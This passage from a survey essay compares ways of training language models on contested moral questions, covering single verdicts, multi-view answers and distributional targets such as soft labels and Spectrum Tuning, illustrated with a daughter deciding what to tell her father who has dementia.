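Delphi shows how short verdicts make auditing easier. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with one. Delphi's error rate was 1.3 percent overall but about 6 percent for socioeconomic groups such as poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people "should have" each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2 percent.

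According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's website soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Delphi also rated it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion.

However, giving one verdict at a time didn't make Delphi consistent. It called practising the drums okay at 12:15 and rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret cruel, but okay "if others don't see it". It called genocide wrong, but okay if it created jobs. A reference answer controls the model's response only to questions the model treats as similar, and a small change in wording can change the verdict.

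Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, Delphi+, they had at least three people check Delphi's answer to each of 78,131 queries from the public website. When the checkers disagreed, the training data kept their different answers, so some questions had more than one reference answer. The error rate on the human rights test fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. The second, a hybrid version, combines Delphi's verdicts with ten general moral rules and searches for the judgement that best fits them all. It was 3.7 percent more accurate on morally charged trick questions but 2.0 percent less accurate on the ordinary test examples.

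A fixed answer can also treat different cases alike. If one father takes the news calmly and another grieves afresh each time, always giving A is only superficially consistent. The reference answers need to vary with the facts that matter, and the daughter's question doesn't mention how her father reacts. An expert could write a conditional answer or ask her about his reaction first. But if A is bad advice for most fathers, a model that always gives it will usually give bad advice.

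### Keeping to cases on which people agree

The last argument is that developers can keep single reference answers for moral questions on which people agree. Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that finds important similarities between people's moral systems. This suggests that many such questions exist.

Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS dataset to measure what models know about ethics, and their method shows how a developer might find moral questions on which people largely agree. The dataset has over 130,000 examples and deliberately leaves out ambiguous dilemmas. Crowdworkers wrote scenarios, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. They took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent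 agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political or sexual posts.

The writers and labellers came from the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India who labelled the commonsense morality section matched the existing labels 93.9 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign of some disagreement between cultures.

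Whether such a filter would exclude the daughter's question depends on how many people are surveyed and what they are asked. Three random members of the reference population would all choose the same answer 16 percent of the time. If they were asked only whether she may say "at the shops", 70 percent of the population would answer no, and all three would agree 37 percent of the time. A filter that required three matching answers would therefore treat more than a third of such questions as settled. The Reddit filter, with its 100 votes, would almost never make this mistake.

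Many studies can't collect 100 votes per question. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) used three annotators to label whether actions broke moral rules. All three agreed on 83 percent of the labels for low-ambiguity scenarios and 70 percent for high-ambiguity ones, so unanimity among three people is only a weak sign that a case is settled. People can also agree that an action breaks a rule but disagree on what to do. Most people, including those who recommend B, would probably accept that B deceives the father.

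*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap. Three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them agreed on the right decision only about two thirds of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.32 to 0.36 for the right decision, but 0.92 for what would benefit the person described. Similarly, people might agree that "at the shops" would comfort the father and still disagree about whether his daughter should say it.

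The model also has to recognise contested questions. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 scenarios that Reddit users disagreed about and tested whether models were less certain about them than about clear cases. Given one scenario of each kind, the best of three models was less certain about the contested one 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test dates from 2020, and current models may do much better. But training on single answers would lower a model's score if it made the model equally certain about contested and settled questions.

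Whether a case is clear also depends on how much detail it includes. ETHICS treats "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. By the same convention, "I lied to my father about where my mother was" could pass the filter as wrong. Adding that he has dementia and she has died makes the question contested. If the model applies what it learned from the short version to the longer one, it will become less likely to recommend B, even though the developer left the daughter's question out of the training data. So a developer who trains only on settled cases still influences the model's verdicts on contested ones, without choosing those verdicts.

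## The case for one answer that presents several views

A developer who doesn't want to choose between A, B and C can put all three in the reference answer. The daughter then gets one answer that describes each option, gives the reasons for it and leaves the decision to her. The developer doesn't need a new loss function or several reference answers to each question.

### A reference answer for the daughter

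A multi-view reference answer to her question could read:

> Families and professionals disagree about this. Some would tell him gently that she has died, because his question is sincere and some people find the news easier to bear over time. Others would spare him from hearing it again and talk about her instead, perhaps by asking how they met. That avoids a lie, although he may notice that you haven't answered. Others would say that she's at the shops, because they think a comforting untruth is kinder than fresh grief every day. But he may wait for her to come home, or realise that you lied and stop trusting you. It may help to think about how he has reacted before, and what he would have wanted when he was well.

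When A, B and C are separate reference answers, they are alternative continuations of the same question, so training on A with the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of B. In the multi-view answer they come one after another. Making the sentence about the shops more probable in its place doesn't lower the probability of the earlier sentence about telling him the truth, and the loss can approach zero with all three views still in the answer. Training does make other ways of answering less probable, including a reply that simply recommends A. A model trained only on answers that survey several views may be worse at giving a recommendation when the daughter asks for one.

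Models were already starting to give this kind of answer without any special effort from developers. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* examined why models seem to give less varied answers after alignment training. Much of the apparent loss occurred because the aligned models left out irrelevant and unhelpful content and gave longer answers, which combined material the base model would have spread over several attempts. A model can therefore give 100 daughters nearly the same answer while telling each of them about more of the options than the base model would in one attempt.

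### The philosophers' columns

Bang and colleagues made an early case for answering moral questions with several views. They wanted a system that would prompt people to think, as Socrates did, rather than act as an oracle. Their data consisted of 1,295 reader questions from the Ethicist column of the *New York Times*, each with one philosopher's reply.

The AiSocrates system prompted an existing model with 178 billion parameters and showed it only two worked examples, instead of fine-tuning a model on the replies. The system first selected up to three moral principles that seemed relevant to the question, partly from a collection of 300,000 rules of thumb. The model then wrote a passage based on the first principle and added one for each of the others.

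On 130 test questions, annotators compared the system's answer with the philosopher's without knowing which was which. They found several perspectives in 62.31 percent of the system's answers and about 67 percent of the philosophers'. But they judged only 43.07 percent of the system's answers coherent, and its answers tended to drift off the subject as they got longer.

Asking for several perspectives is a fairly weak requirement, because perspectives needn't disagree. In one of the published examples, a reader asks what to do about a housemate who plans to quarantine in their shared apartment after a holiday in Spain during the Covid-19 pandemic. The system chose two principles that anyone could accept together: tell your housemate about the risk to others, and don't spend time with friends who have flu. An answer to the daughter could likewise offer two perspectives by recommending A for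 two reasons, without mentioning B or C. Bang and colleagues also concede that some of the readers' questions may have only one responsible answer, whatever principles one holds.

They then checked whether automatic comparison with the philosopher's text could replace the annotators. The table shows how often annotators found several perspectives in answers that scored low or high on three such measures. ROUGE-2 and SacreBLEU count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares meaning.

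| Measure | Several perspectives, low-scoring answers | Several perspectives, high-scoring answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 62.50% | 67.65% |
| SacreBLEU | 61.54% | 56.00% |
| BERTScore | 51.35% | 69.77% |

Only the difference for BERTScore was statistically significant. The average ROUGE-2 score was 3.68 out of 100, so the system's answers shared almost no phrases with the philosophers', even when annotators thought well of them. Bang and colleagues warn that any comparison with a reference text can penalise an answer for relying on a different but valid principle. This also applies to SFT, because cross-entropy scores a model on the exact words of the reference. A reference answer that includes several views is more complete, but the model still has to reproduce one particular way of presenting them.

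### Merging several answers into one

One way to write a multi-view answer is to merge answers that people have already given. Chitale and colleagues did this for peer reviews and for image captions. They used a language model to combine the texts, and aimed to make each shared point only once and add nothing new.

They chose these tasks by measuring how much the references for the same input differ in meaning. They turned each reference into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, compared every pair, and calculated an entropy score from the similarities. A score near 0 means the references are nearly equivalent, and a score of 1 means they vary as much as texts picked at random from the whole task.

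| Task | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Translation | 0.15 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.35 |
| Peer review | 0.61 |
| Image captioning | 0.62 |
| Story writing | 0.90 |
| Dialogue | 0.92 |

Chitale and colleagues argue that merging suits the middle of this scale, where references differ but overlap. But the scale measures how much references vary, not whether they contradict each other. The daughter can't follow both "Tell him that she has died" and "don't tell him that she has died", yet the two may have similar vectors because they share nearly all their words.

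For peer reviews, Chitale and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model in three ways: on the single review whose writer was most confident, on every review as a separate target, and on the merged review. Thirty researchers then ranked the reviews that these three models and the base model wrote for 50 papers, from 1 (best) to 4, by how much of the original reviews they covered.

| Training target | Average rank | Average length in tokens |
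|---|---|---|
| Merged review | 1.70 | 705 |
| None (base model) | 2.51 | 435 |
| Most confident review | 2.81 | 594 |
| Every review separately | 2.98 | 508 |

Longer reviews have room for more points, but length can't explain the whole ranking, because the base model wrote the shortest reviews and came second. A bigger limitation is that the researchers judged the reviews on coverage, which merging is meant to improve, and not on whether they were correct or useful to a paper's authors. The captions are a fairer test because annotators ranked them on accuracy and naturalness. Merging also came first on captions, with an average rank of 1.87 against 2.64 to 2.82 for the alternatives.

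When references conflict, the merged text keeps the claim with the most support, and this rule is a problem for moral questions. It is sensible for captions. If one person describes the ball in a photograph as orange and another as red, agreement among the captions is evidence of the ball's colour, because it has only one. The rule is also harmless when reviewers disagree about a fact that one of them has misread.

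If the rule were applied to ten people's answers to the daughter, with five for A, three for B and two for C, it would keep A and delete "at the shops". It might also keep parts of the other answers, such as B's concern to spare him distress or C's suggestion of talking about her, since neither conflicts with telling him the truth gently. The result would be a kinder version of A, so the merging would have acted as a majority vote on the verdict, which a multi-view answer is supposed to avoid. Talat and colleagues' objection to averaging moral judgements applies here too.

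Keeping both sides of a contradiction isn't enough either if the answer doesn't attribute them to different people. In one published example, a review by the model trained on merged reviews lists a paper's "innovative" components under strengths and the same components' lack of novelty under weaknesses. The researchers who submitted the paper might guess that reviewers disagree, but the review presents both claims as one reviewer's opinion.

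Attributing each view to the people who hold it solves this problem. "Some families would tell him" and "others would say she's at the shops" are both true, so one text can contain them without contradicting itself. A developer could instruct the merging model to attribute opposing verdicts and apply the best-supported-claim rule only to matters of fact. The text then describes what people would do without advising the daughter.

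### Measuring coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani recommend judging multi-view answers by two measures. If H is the set of views that people support and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Coverage is the share of people's views that the answer includes. Validity is the share of the answer's views that people support. Wu and Bodhwani want both because a model can raise its coverage by adding more views, including unsupported ones.

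Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, add a weighted form of coverage in which each view counts according to how many people hold it. With the invented shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and with D as the cruel lie that nobody supports, the measures give:

| Views in the answer | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
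| B and C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C and D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Only validity distinguishes the last two answers. The choice between the two kinds of coverage also matters, because leaving out the most popular view lowers the score on the first measure no more than leaving out any other view would, but halves the score on the second.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used coverage to test eight models on 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other matters of value. In their study, 1,208 people in the United States each answered three of the questions. Participants wrote a short statement of their view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint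 if the group's average rating was at least 4. This method is more convincing than having another model judge the answers, because the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that satisfied exactly one group on each question would score about 0.17, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models covered it raised the score to only 0.69. All eight models date from April 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

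The weighted results are less favourable to multi-view answers. The models averaged 0.48, but an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and only one of the eight models scored higher than that. This could support giving only the most popular answer, though a real single-verdict answer would presumably also fall short of 0.52. That figure assumes that the largest group would feel represented, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view often disagree about whether a text expresses it.

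Coverage can also depend on what the user reveals. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks people's comments into separate claims and counts how many a model's answer includes. Models covered fewer views when given the user's beliefs. If the daughter mentions that she hates lying, she may hear less about B, which is probably the option she has thought about least.

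### Rewarding a model for covering more views

A developer can also train a model directly to cover several views. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) started with SFT on about 16,000 multi-view answers written by a language model. Each answer lists several perspectives and then summarizes them for the user. The second stage uses a reference list of views instead of a reference text. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable.

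The score has three parts:

- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, is based on the share of the reference views that the answer includes.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3, is based on the share of the answer's perspectives that differ from one another.
- **Format**, worth up to 0.2, rewards the correct layout.

To measure coverage, a second model estimates how similar each perspective in the answer is to each reference view. A perspective matches a view only if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity exceeds a threshold. The program removes both before looking for the next match, so that a vague sentence about kindness can't count as both views B and C.

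The uniqueness reward kept the model from gaining matches simply by writing more. When Fu and colleagues removed it, the model's answers grew longer and longer. But when they gave the uniqueness reward as much weight as coverage, a separate measure of coverage fell from 54.6 to 43.7 on questions with five reference views, so a small weight worked best.

Training improved how well an 8-billion-parameter model's answers expressed the reference views. On test questions from the same dataset, the trained model scored 47.2 out of 100, while the untrained version scored 27.3 when Fu and colleagues asked it for several perspectives. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the same kind of request. On an automated version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, training raised the smaller model's score from 0.337 to 0.428, still slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441. Some of the trained model's advantage on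 the first test may therefore come from learning what this dataset's perspectives look like. A strong model may not need special training if it is clearly told to present several views.

None of the three rewards measures validity. Suppose the reference list contains A, B and C, and the model's answer presents all three plus an invalid perspective, D. The answer still earns full marks for coverage because it includes every reference view, and for uniqueness because its four perspectives all differ. Only the model's first-stage training and the penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour might keep D out. A developer could fix this by subtracting points for each perspective that matches nothing on the list, but the model would then also lose points for a valid perspective missing from the list.

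### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) announced a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

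Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes guidance that a model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and "help the user reflect", but shouldn't treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model that follows this advice wouldn't have to recite all three positions if the daughter says she plans to answer "at the shops". It might mention that her father could wait for his wife to return, and then help her with what she has chosen.

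Guidance on an earlier version of the Model Spec came closer to asking for answers that present several views. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reported that a model must not steer users by leaving out important perspectives, so it should answer a question about climate policy with both economic and environmental arguments. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, which suggests that OpenAI still wants roughly the same kind of answer.

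Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. Multi-view reference answers could have the same weakness if a developer writes them only for questions where everyone already expects disagreement. They may then not help a model recognise a less familiar dispute, such as the one about the daughter's father.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, according to Mowshowitz, whereas OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action. A character-based approach presumably leaves the model more room to judge whether the daughter needs three options or advice.

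### Who chooses the views

Leaving D out of the reference answer and including B are both moral judgements. A strict opponent of lying would object to a text that presents "at the shops" as a reasonable option, even if it also presents the truth. The developer no longer has to rank A, B and C but still has to decide which options to include.

The methods above differ in who or what makes this decision. In AiSocrates, it depends on the principles the system selects, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that harmful principles could lead to harmful answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave it to their American participants, so any view that forms its own group counts. In Fu and colleagues' dataset, a language model wrote the perspectives and people then reviewed them. Fu and colleagues note that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

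The developer also has to decide what counts as a separate view. Supporters of A might include people who would tell the father every time and people who would tell him once and then change the subject. If the developer counts these as two views, the list has four items, and an answer that covers only the first kind of A, along with B and C, drops from full coverage to 0.75 solely because of how the views were counted. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from arguments, found that models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints.

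Even so, deciding which views to list is a smaller judgement than choosing the verdict. With the multi-view answer, the daughter hears all three options and can reject any of them. The developer then influences her mostly through the order of the options and the reasons and risks given for them. The reference answer above lists telling the truth first and attaches the most serious risk to B, and a supporter of B could fairly complain about both. A developer can vary the order across the 1,000 versions of the question, but the choice of reasons and risks is harder to balance.

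### False balance

Giving each view the same space can suggest that they have equal support. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on gun control. About 61 percent of participants supported one of them, and about 5 percent supported another. Giving each a paragraph would mislead a reader about public opinion. If a survey exists, the developer can add the percentage of people who support each view, though this might encourage the daughter to pick the most popular option when she should be thinking about her father.

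A more serious kind of false balance concerns facts. Whether a particular father's grief eases with repetition is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer yet, and evidence from his past reactions should count for more than the number of people on each side. A multi-view answer that attributes every claim to "some" or "others" can make such a fact look like a matter of opinion. It should use these attributions only for value judgments and state facts directly.

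Models may also learn to present several views on questions that have only one acceptable answer. Whenever a situation in Fu and colleagues' data had fewer than five distinct perspectives, a language model added more until it had five. A model trained on such data could learn that every moral question has at least five defensible answers. If the daughter asked whether a carer may steal from her father, she should get one answer. Developers can include settled questions with single verdicts in the training data, but the model still has to recognise which questions are settled.

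Covering more views also doesn't guarantee that people will see a model as neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of the same models. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). With only seven models and 15 questions, this result could easily be due to chance. But the pattern is plausible, because a bland answer that takes no position can seem neutral while representing almost nobody's view.

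### When someone needs a decision

The father will ask again tomorrow, and the daughter needs something to say. She may already know that people disagree, which could be why she asked, so a list of three options with reasons might not help her decide. If she has asked for a recommendation, withholding one isn't obviously better for her agency, since she chose to ask for advice.

One remedy is to expand the conditional answer an expert might write. The daughter would start with A, move to C if her father grieves afresh each time he is told, and use B as a last resort if nothing else calms him. This answer includes all three options, and she can act on it. But it takes a position on when to use each one, so someone who thinks lying is always wrong, or that telling him even once is cruel, would reject it.

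Another remedy is to present the three views and then recommend one. The daughter gets a fair account of the alternatives and can see what she would give up by following the recommendation. However, the developer again has to choose between A, B and C, and training will make that recommendation as predictable as any other reference answer. This is still better than giving only a verdict, because a daughter who disagrees with the recommendation can read the reasons for the other options.

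Neither remedy helps if the father himself asks a voice assistant the question. He isn't deciding how his question should be answered, and an assistant that explained that some families would tell him his wife had died would be giving him the news. The assistant has to tell him, say something untrue or change the subject, so somebody has to choose among these responses before he asks.

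## The case for a distribution of answers

Voice assistants don't have to give every father the same answer. If 100 fathers ask, the assistants could tell about 50 that their wives have died, tell about 30 that their wives are at the shops, and change the subject with the other 20. A developer who wants this sets a distributional target. Supporters of this approach treat disagreement as information about the question, so in their view a model that always gives A leaves some of that information out, even if A is good advice. Whether a view's popularity gives it any moral authority is a separate question, and the methods below would work just as well if the developer chose the shares on a basis other than popularity.

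### Human label variation

Machine-learning researchers have usually treated disagreement between annotators as a fault in their data. Several annotators label each item, and the most common label becomes the ground truth. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank calls plausible differences between annotators "human label variation", which excludes errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the views can't all hold.

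Majority voting discards minority views and can label similar content inconsistently. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, concludes that the majority label typically reflects a Western, white, male perspective. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, illustrate the inconsistency with two posts that contain the same phrase. The posts get opposite labels if most of one post's annotators find the phrase offensive and most of the other's don't.

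The same thing would happen with the daughter's question. Suppose that three randomly chosen people judge each of the 1,000 versions and say only whether she may answer "at the shops". Although 70 percent of the population would say no, "yes" would win the vote on about 216 versions, purely because of who was asked. A model trained on the majority labels would then be trained to answer those versions differently from the rest, although no difference between the versions explains the labels.

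Davani and colleagues trained a model on every annotator's labels, using a shared network to process the text and a separate output layer for each annotator. On seven yes-or-no tasks about hate speech and emotions, it did as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels. The spread of its predicted labels also tracked disagreement among the annotators better than the usual measures of model uncertainty did.

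This approach depends on knowing the annotators, and a new user isn't one of them. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) applies a similar method to moral judgements of texts. Averaging the predictions for all annotators gives a single result, but it introduces noise, partly because the annotators' assignments overlap little and unevenly.

### Soft labels

A simpler method needs only the totals. An ordinary label gives one answer a weight of 1 and every other answer 0. A soft label divides the weight among the answers, so the daughter's question gets 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The cross-entropy loss becomes

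L = −0.5 log p_A − 0.3 log p_B − 0.2 log p_C

This loss is the average over many randomly chosen respondents, so it trains the model towards giving each answer a probability equal to the share of the population that gives it, as drawing a new respondent each time does. Each training step changes an answer's score in proportion to its weight minus its current probability.

Soft labels also help with D, the cruel lie, which the altered losses for a single reference answer could not distinguish from C. If nobody in the reference population recommends D, its weight is zero, and one step of size 1 from the base model described earlier has this effect:

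| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the soft label | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Starting probability | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Change in score | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Probability after one step | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

However, if 2 percent of the population did recommend D, the soft label would train the model to recommend it 2 percent of the time.

The evidence for soft labels comes mainly from classifiers. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared them with single labels on three datasets of images and text. Soft labels gave the same or better accuracy and reduced the KL divergence between the annotators' labels and the model's predictions by an average of 32 percent. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought some models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further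 from them on unanimous ones, and those models marked too many comments as contested. A language model with the same fault might give the daughter a good range of answers about her father but treat stealing from him as partly a matter of opinion.

### Scruples

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021), in *SCRUPLES*, applied distributional targets to everyday moral questions. They collected 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 626,714 votes from other users. Each vote blames the anecdote's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asks for more information. In one anecdote, the author keeps quiet about a friend who is cheating on his wife. Seven voters blamed the author and eight blamed the friend, but a majority label would record only that the friend was in the wrong.

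Lourie and colleagues wanted their model to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If an ordinary model gives "author" a probability of 0.5, this may be a confident prediction that people are evenly split, or a prediction that nearly everyone agrees, with the direction uncertain. Their model instead has a Dirichlet-multinomial output, which gives a positive number for each answer. Dividing each number by the total gives the expected shares, and a larger total means less uncertainty about them. For the daughter's question, outputs of 50, 30 and 20 give the same expected shares as outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But the standard deviation of A's share is about 5 percentage points with the larger numbers and 35 with the smaller ones. A developer could use this difference to tell questions that the model confidently predicts to be contested from questions where its predictions are uncertain.

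No model can get a perfect score when people disagree. Even a model that predicted the exact shares for the daughter's question would have an average loss of 1.03, because individual answers would still vary. Lourie and colleagues therefore estimated the best achievable score, which they call BEST. They first fitted a general pattern of how votes split across all the anecdotes. They then combined this pattern with each anecdote's own votes to get a range of plausible true shares, and averaged the loss a model would have if it predicted those shares exactly.

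On the test anecdotes, BEST was 0.742. Giving the five labels equal probability scores 1.609, and the best model scored 1.030, about two thirds of the way from there to BEST. That model dates from 2019, so current ones may do much better. BEST also assumes that people vote independently, but forum users can read earlier comments before they vote. If they follow one another, the votes are more unanimous than their private opinions, so BEST is too low.

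Changing the form of the label reduced the loss by much less than the remaining gap to BEST. With the same underlying model, majority labels gave a loss of 1.043 on the development set, while soft labels and the Dirichlet method both gave 1.027. Lourie and colleagues think the main difficulty was understanding long, complicated stories.

They also tested whether a few underlying concerns explain people's differences, as moral foundations theory suggests. They gave 20 short dilemmas to 1,000 further annotators, who chose the less ethical of two actions in each. A linear model that gave each person a position on a few hidden traits explained little more than a model that treated a person's 20 answers as unrelated, possibly because the dilemmas paired actions at random. In another example from the dataset, the choice is whether it is worse to be hurt that a friend had an abortion or to make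 a roommate pay for food, and a person's answer may not reveal much about their values.

Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred short written value profiles from people's past judgements. The profiles kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in those judgements, and grouping people by profile predicted their answers far better than using the same number of demographic groups. Value profiles matter for distributional targets because people's answers to different questions are correlated. A model could match the share of people who give each answer to every question and still combine answers in ways that hardly any real person would.

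### Written answers

A soft label requires a short list of options, but the daughter wants written advice, and answer A alone can be worded in countless ways. A developer can handle this by training on many sampled answers or by grouping answers by stance.

With sampling, each training example is one person's written answer, for example when a different person answers each of the 1,000 versions. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested this on classifiers by drawing one label at a time from the annotators' distribution. Training on these sampled labels closely matched training on the full soft label, while training on majority labels did much worse. The fit deteriorated when each sampled label was kept longer before a new one was drawn, which is further evidence for a single pass through many people's answers.

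With grouping, someone sorts the possible answers into stances such as A, B and C, and the target covers only the stances. Surveys already do this with multiple-choice options, which makes survey data attractive for training. But learning to choose options may not change what a model writes. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tuned models on the distribution of people's survey answers. Training on one topic improved the match with people's answers on almost every other topic, but the models' answers to open questions did not discernibly change, possibly because the training covered only the letters of the options. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, one-sided training on full option sentences did carry over to free text.

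A model can also give the shares accurately when asked without answering in proportion to them. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) distinguishes the distribution a model states when asked from the probabilities it gives to its own answers. The stated distribution is closer to human opinion, while the probabilities are too concentrated on one or two options. A model might therefore correctly tell the daughter that about half of people would choose A, but recommend A nearly every time. If the aim is only to inform her about public opinion, the developer may not need distributional training.

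### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, developed a form of SFT that trains on many sampled answers at once. They compiled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' opinions, poems and draws from random-number distributions. The method has five steps:

1. Pick a task and write down its description, such as "advice that different adults would give this daughter".
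2. Add many outputs for the task in random order. For the daughter, these might be A, C, A, A, B and so on. If each output answers a different question, the question comes first.
3. Leave out the description 20 percent of the time, so that the model also learns to infer the task from the examples.
4. Calculate the cross-entropy loss on the outputs alone, ignoring the description and the questions. If the description is missing, ignore the first output too, since the model had no way to predict it.
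5. Go through the data only once, to limit overfitting.

When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description to go on, so it minimises expected loss by giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people expected to choose it. Training on later outputs teaches the model to adjust those probabilities to the answers it has already seen. If the first six people all chose A, the description may refer to a group that strongly favours A, and the model should raise A's probability.

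Sorensen and colleagues first measured how ordinary instruction tuning affects this ability. They gave models a description and a few examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and asked for the next output. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. On general capability tests, by contrast, it raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two.

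When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 42.1 to 40.4 percent. But its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the tuned model was often very sure of a wrong answer.

The main test for the daughter's question is whether a model can match a population's answers from only a description and a question. The table reports results on two opinion datasets that Sorensen and colleagues kept out of training, GlobalOQA (international survey questions) and Habermas (policy questions). The measure is Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence that is also zero for a perfect match.

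| Data and model | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOQA, Gemma | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOQA, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOQA, Llama | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Habermas, Gemma | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Habermas, Qwen | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Habermas, Llama | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

Across all seven held-out datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target better than the base model in ten of 21 comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one. The instruction-tuned models were further from the target than the base models in 20 of the 21.

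The improvement over the base models is fairly small, but the figures omit an important advantage because they count only the probability that a model gives to valid answers. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning put more than 90 percent of their probability on valid answers, compared with only about half for the base models. Spectrum Tuning therefore kept roughly the base models' spread of opinion and made it usable.

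Matching a population may not require many outputs in each example. When Sorensen and colleagues calculated the loss on only the first output, the average divergence was 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the full method. The later outputs mainly helped models learn from examples in the prompt. A developer who only wants the right mix of A, B and C could probably use ordinary SFT on varied data.

The method has not yet produced a good adviser. Models trained with it do worse than instruction-tuned models on general capability tests and often fail to follow precise instructions, such as a required length. Sorensen and colleagues suggest the models may work best for short outputs. The opinion tests used fixed options, so they don't show whether the daughter would get well-written advice.

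### Stance-distribution matching

Developers usually follow SFT with reward-based training, as Fu and colleagues did, often using another model to score the answers. A higher setting of the parameter β weakens the penalty for moving away from the base model. At the optimum, a reward gap of Δ between two answers multiplies the odds between them by e^(βΔ). If A scores 0.1 higher than B and β is 100, A's odds over B grow about 22,000-fold. Reward-based training could therefore undo the effect of distributional training during SFT.

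*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* proposes a way to keep the reward and control the mix of perspectives. The developer chooses a target share for each perspective, and the model then solves this problem:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(model ‖ base model)

subject to: KL(model's shares ‖ target shares) ≤ ε

The tolerance, ε, is the maximum allowed difference between the model's shares and the target. If reward training alone would keep the difference within ε, the constraint has no effect.

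The paper's first theorem shows that the best solution differs from the result of reward training alone only in how often each perspective appears. Answers within a perspective keep their relative probabilities, so if one way of advising A was twice as probable as another, it still is. The developer can therefore bring back B and C without making the answers that advise A worse.

The second theorem gives the shares themselves. Each perspective's share is proportional to

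(share under reward training alone)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

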